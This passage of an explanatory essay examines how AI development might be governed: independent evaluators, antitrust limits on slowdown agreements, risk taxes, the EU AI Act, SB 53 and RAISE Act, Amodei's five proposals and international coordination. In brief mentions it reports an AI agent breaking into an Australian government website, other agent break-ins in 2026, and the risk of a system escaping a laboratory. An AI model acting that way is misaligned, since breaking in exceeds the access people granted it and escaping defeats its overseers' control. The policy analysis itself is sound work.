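The NRC's resident inspectors are a closer precedent for this than INPO's visiting teams. INPO could borrow inspectors from other plants because the plants' owners had few secrets from each other. OpenAI is very unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers examine its training methods, so the evaluators would have to come from elsewhere. They would also need to know as much about the technology as the people they were checking, which INPO achieved by matching the industry's salaries. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99m in 2010, which leading AI developers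 could easily afford between them.

The evaluators' independence would be harder to secure. They have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. They also need somebody who will act on what they find. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. An evaluator who can warn only those executives may achieve as little as certification did in the chemical industry.

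### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

American antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to release products more slowly looks like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court did not accept this as a justification for restricting competition.

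Ostrom's eight features of lasting commons institutions include the right to organise without interference from outside authorities, which AI developers don't clearly have. They can lobby together for a law and publish safety research, but agreeing on the pace of development, or penalising a developer that breaks such an agreement, is riskier under competition law. This is why AI companies want an exemption.

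Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Suspicion is reasonable, because developers could profit from a slowdown that did little for safety. Suppose that a joint delay saves five developers $3bn each in racing costs and costs their customers $20bn in postponed benefits. Society gains $25bn if the delay prevents $30bn of expected harm, but loses $3bn if it prevents only $2bn. The developers would sign in both cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the public benefits.

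Competition law matters more for some agreements than others. Askell and colleagues note that companies can agree to maintain a level of safety and still compete on everything else. Developers that use the same test for dangerous abilities can still compete freely for customers, but agreeing on a release date would restrict that competition. An exemption could cover shared tests, evaluators and penalties for developers that don't admit the evaluators, but exclude prices and ordinary product plans. For an agreement on pace, officials would need to check that the danger justified the delay. Such a check would protect customers better than a general exemption, but the restraint would then depend on government.

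### What a perfect agreement leaves out

Even if nobody cheated, evaluators saw everything and the law allowed the agreement, the rules would still reflect the interests of the developers who made them. Another of Ostrom's eight features is that most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. In a fishing village, the people who make the rules are largely those who would go hungry if the fish disappeared, but most of the people whom an AI disaster would harm don't run an AI company.

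In the example of five firms, society's loss from a disaster is three times the industry's. If the firms agreed on how much to spend on safety, they would therefore stop when the last dollar prevented three dollars of harm to society, whatever the exact relation between spending and risk.

For the worst disasters, the ratio could be far higher. If the pandemic in the earlier example, which did $1,000tn of harm, also cost AI developers $5tn, developers under a perfect agreement would stop adding to safety spending once another dollar would prevent only about $200 of harm. Unless they also cared about outsiders, they could keep the agreement and still refuse to pay $1bn for a measure that prevented $150bn of expected harm.

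## What can taxes, safety rules and public money do?

Governments can act for the people left out of an agreement among developers. They can put a price on dangerous conduct, which works well when the harm is measurable. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so requiring a minimum level of care is more practical. But the laws passed so far mostly let developers decide how careful to be.

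### A tax on risk

Pigou's remedy for an external cost is a tax equal to that cost. In the example of five firms, a disaster costs the firm that causes it $100bn and everyone else $1,400bn, so the right tax is $14bn for each percentage point of risk the firm creates. The firm then takes the full $1,500bn loss into account. If spending reduces risk along the same curve as before, the firm spends $5.0bn on safety, the best amount for society, and owes about $0.9bn in tax on the remaining risk. Unlike damages, the tax is due before any disaster, so the firm can't escape it by going bankrupt afterwards.

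It is hard to work out how much to charge each firm for the risk of a disaster that has never happened. A town can weigh the soot from a chimney, but here officials would have to estimate each firm's risk, and their estimate would have to fall when the firm took more care.

| Tax on the firm | Safety spending | Chance that the firm causes a disaster | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
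| None, or a flat fee of any size | $2.3bn | 1% | $15bn |
| A tenth of the right rate | $3.2bn | 0.4% | $6.3bn |
| The right rate | $5.0bn | 0.07% | $1bn |
| Ten times the right rate | $7.3bn | 0.007% | $0.1bn |

A flat fee doesn't make the firm more careful, because the firm pays the same whatever it does. With this curve, officials who have to guess the rate should guess high, because safety spending and harm together cost society about $1.4bn per firm when the rate is ten times too high and about $3.4bn when it is ten times too low.

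### When a limit works better than a price

In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman asked when a government should set a price and when it should set a quantity. If officials knew every cost and benefit, the choice wouldn't matter, because each price would lead to a known quantity. His paper *Prices vs. Quantities* gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offers a price per flight, the airlines with the lowest costs will fly, but nobody knows how many flights they will offer. Too few would be a disaster, and extra ones would be useless. Ordering each airline to supply a set number wastes some money but provides the flights needed.

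The same reasoning applies to testing an AI model before release. Suppose officials expect the first month of testing to cost $1bn, the second $2bn and so on, but every month may turn out to cost $1bn more or $1bn less than that, with equal chances. They can require five months of testing, or they can charge the developer $5bn for each month that it skips. Under the charge, the developer tests for four months if costs are high and six if they are low. The average loss to society, compared with the ideal amount of testing, depends on how much harm each month prevents:

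| Harm that testing prevents | Loss with the charge | Loss with the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn in every month | $0 | $0.5bn |
| $9bn in the fourth month, $5bn in the fifth, $1bn in the sixth | $1.6bn | $0.1bn |

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

Here σ² is the variance of the error about costs, c is how fast the cost of another month rises, and b is how fast the harm prevented by another month falls. In the example, σ² and c are both 1, so the price is $0.5bn better than the limit when b is 0 and $1.5bn worse when b is 4. A limit is therefore better if falling a little short does much more damage than a little extra care would prevent. This may be true of AI safety if a model becomes far more dangerous below some level of care, though nobody knows whether such a level exists.

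*On the superiority of corrective taxes to quantity regulation* argues that Weitzman's reasoning holds only if the government must charge one fixed rate. Officials could instead charge $9bn for skipping the fourth month of testing, $5bn for the fifth and $1bn for the sixth, and the developer would then choose the ideal amount. This is correct, but officials would have to know how much harm skipping each month would cause.

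One of Weitzman's footnotes may matter more for AI. In it, he notes that it is very hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an inspector can check whether a developer keeps dangerous tests off the internet, even if the inspector can't tell how much this reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

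### Charging data centres for the grid

Some of AI's external costs can be measured. A utility builds power lines and plants for the demand it expects. If a data centre uses less electricity than planned, the utility may recover the cost of the unused capacity from its other customers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a data centre reserves capacity that costs $100m a year and uses half of it. Under the rule it pays at least $85m, which leaves at most $15m for other customers. If it paid only for what it used, other customers could have to pay $50m.

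By mid-2026, Virginia lawmakers had also approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in such taxes. Utilities already measure electricity, tax offices already know how to collect and audit payments, and Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

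A charge for electricity does little to reduce accidents, because careful and careless developers pay the same rate. It also makes safety tests slightly more expensive, because they use electricity.

### A minimum for everyone

A safety rule can help a developer that wants to be careful but fears losing customers. In an earlier example, a firm skipped a worthwhile month of testing only because a rival would have taken $2bn of its business in the meantime. If the law makes both firms test for a month, neither takes the other's customers, and each is at least $0.8bn better off.

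A rule can also require more safety than the firms would agree to among themselves. If the law required all five firms to buy the $8bn safety measure they had refused, they would pay $40bn in total and get $25bn of protection for themselves, and the measure would spare the public $50bn of expected harm.

However, firms need a financial reason to obey the rule. A firm that secretly skipped the $8bn measure would save $7bn, after allowing for the extra risk to itself. If inspectors caught half of such firms, the penalty would have to exceed $14bn to deter them. A minimum standard also gives developers no reason to exceed it, and it can go out of date within months as models improve.

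### What the laws require

Three laws regulate the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of their duties apply to large developers.

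| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
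| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is more | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

None of the three laws sets a numerical limit on the risk a developer may take. Under the two state laws, a developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and must then follow them. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but those that follow its code of practice decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. These laws make it harder for a developer to break its commitments unnoticed, but they still allow it to make weak ones.

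The American fines are also far too small to change a decision worth billions. The EU's maximum fine would reach $14bn only for a company with a turnover of more than $460bn. However, the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, which could cost a developer much more.

Developers can also comply without changing what they do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, and concludes that a company can submit one document for the law and another "for real". In Europe, the duty to report incidents depends on how lawyers read one definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU about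 its agent breaking into the Australian government website.

### Amodei's five proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported both state laws but regards them as laws about transparency. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding tests of frontier models, like those that aircraft must pass. On 30 November he set out a fuller plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a US law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

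1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
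4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels.

The law would cover only frontier developers. States could pass stricter laws, and a developer that obeyed the rules could still be liable for negligence. The second element would change the most, because an official could stop a model even if its developer thought the risk worth taking. The fifth element resembles keeping pace with safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but its effect would depend almost entirely on where the levels are set, which Amodei doesn't specify.

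The wait has a more predictable effect, which may be small. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which Lifland expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, but if they are roughly right, a delay at one stage of development may barely slow the rest.

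### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many companies that make small custom models cannot.

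Fixed costs favour large companies. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200m a year, which is about 0.15% of the $131bn that Anthropic held in June but would be a fifth of the funds of a start-up with $1bn. Amodei's law would exempt the makers of small custom models, so it would mainly hurt a challenger that was just reaching the frontier. The government could avoid this by paying the evaluators itself and charging developers in proportion to their computing power. This would also make the evaluators less dependent on the companies they check.

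Sacks had made a different objection in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they "are the frontier" and could slow down without anyone's permission, and that customers and product liability already gave them reasons to be careful. If these two companies really are far ahead, a slowdown by both would achieve a lot. But his advice works only if both slow down at the same time without agreeing to. Either company would lose customers to the other if it slowed alone, and a joint promise might break competition law, which Sacks didn't want to suspend for them.

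Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' influence could matter most when an agency sets the levels of capability in the fifth proposal, because their staff know the most about what the models can do. That is a good reason for the agency to hire its own experts and publish its reasoning, but a weak reason to have no levels at all, since developers would then set their own.

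### Going slowly while the risks are unknown

A government might also want to slow the use of AI until people know more about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster strikes, some industries that have switched can't go back. Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so the estimated probability μ falls at the rate

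λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if the technology is in fact dangerous.

The paper's illustration starts with a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous (μ) and, if it is, a 5% yearly risk of disaster (λ). After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A disaster does yearly damage worth one to five times what an industry produces with the new technology, and half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up adoption later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption under this plan takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, it takes almost 60.

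A better technology should spread more slowly, though this seems odd. One reason is that misuse does more harm when the technology is more powerful. The other is that when the technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little by comparison.

Firms switch too early because they count only their own part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is

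μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g).

Q is the industry's output with the new technology, δ is the damage to everyone as a multiple of Q, γ is the part of δ that the firm bears, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The new technology's growth rate is g, and the discount rate, ρ, is 4% in the illustration. If δ is 3, γ is 1 and g is 2.6%, the tax starts at 71% of output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. But g is uncertain, and a small increase to 3.8% raises the starting tax to 500% of output, which amounts to a ban.

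Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if officials can't set a separate tax for each industry, they should ban the new technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. A single tax can't target those industries, because the firms that switch first are the ones with the least to lose themselves, and their industries may be the ones that could harm others most.

The model's numbers of years aren't forecasts. It assumes that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology, but developers learned a good deal about AI agents from the break-ins of 2026. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could speed up learning or add to the danger. The model also covers only the use of a technology, not its development, so it leaves out the risk that a system escapes from a laboratory before anybody adopts it.

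Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. In their model, a firm knows more than the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more than others if the technology succeeds. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how far the firm can scale up in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The firm can be left free to go more slowly because it is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that persuades it to hold back would generally persuade society too. This supports the general idea behind Amodei's waiting period, though the model has only one firm and no foreign rival.

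### Public money for safety

All of these rules need people to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal under which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to test every frontier model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's funding at $10m. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth 20 times that amount each year.

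Governments also have to pay for some of the research, because a rule can make developers use an existing safety method but can't make anyone discover a new one. Suppose a discovery would cut each of the five firms' chance of disaster by one percentage point. It would be worth $75bn to society but only $5bn to each firm. If the research cost $8bn, no firm would pay for it alone. If it cost $4bn, each firm would have a reason to pay, but would do better to wait for another firm to pay and then read the results.

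Public budgets are far below such sums. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main public funders, announced a £15m fund for alignment research in 2025. A 0.1% levy on the $7tn of AI spending that Goldman Sachs expects over five years would raise about $1.4bn a year, 140 times the figure for CAISI.

Public money would do the most good where developers have the least reason to spend their own. If a government paid for research that makes chatbots more reliable, developers might spend less on it themselves. The money would be better spent on making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, which Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in. Such defences help no matter which company's model an attacker uses, including a foreign company's or one that anybody can download.

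### Governments have the same problem

A government that regulates strictly protects the whole world but may lose developers to a more lenient country. Suppose ten countries share the harm from AI equally, and each country's safety rule would prevent a further $20bn of expected harm worldwide. Each country gains $2bn from its own rule. If it would lose $3bn of business to the others by regulating alone, it will not regulate. Yet each country would gain $20bn if all ten regulated and no business moved.

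A rule's design affects how easily companies can avoid it. A developer can escape a tax on electricity by building its data centre elsewhere. But the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trains them, and few companies would give up a market of that size. Within the United States, a federal minimum would limit competition between states to have the weakest law. Governments also have to agree on what they are regulating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that they differ on key definitions and on whom they cover.

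Rules about sales are less useful against a military rival. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, which makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

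Governments have made a little diplomatic progress since then. In September the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Britain plans to seek such a pact through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, when it takes over its presidency in 2027.

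Whether a slowdown requires an international agreement depends on how long it needs to last. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and wants the United States to pause and then negotiate. The United States can wait 90 days alone without losing its lead, but if the work takes five years, China would have to wait too. Neither country seems to have agreed to let the other check what its developers are training.
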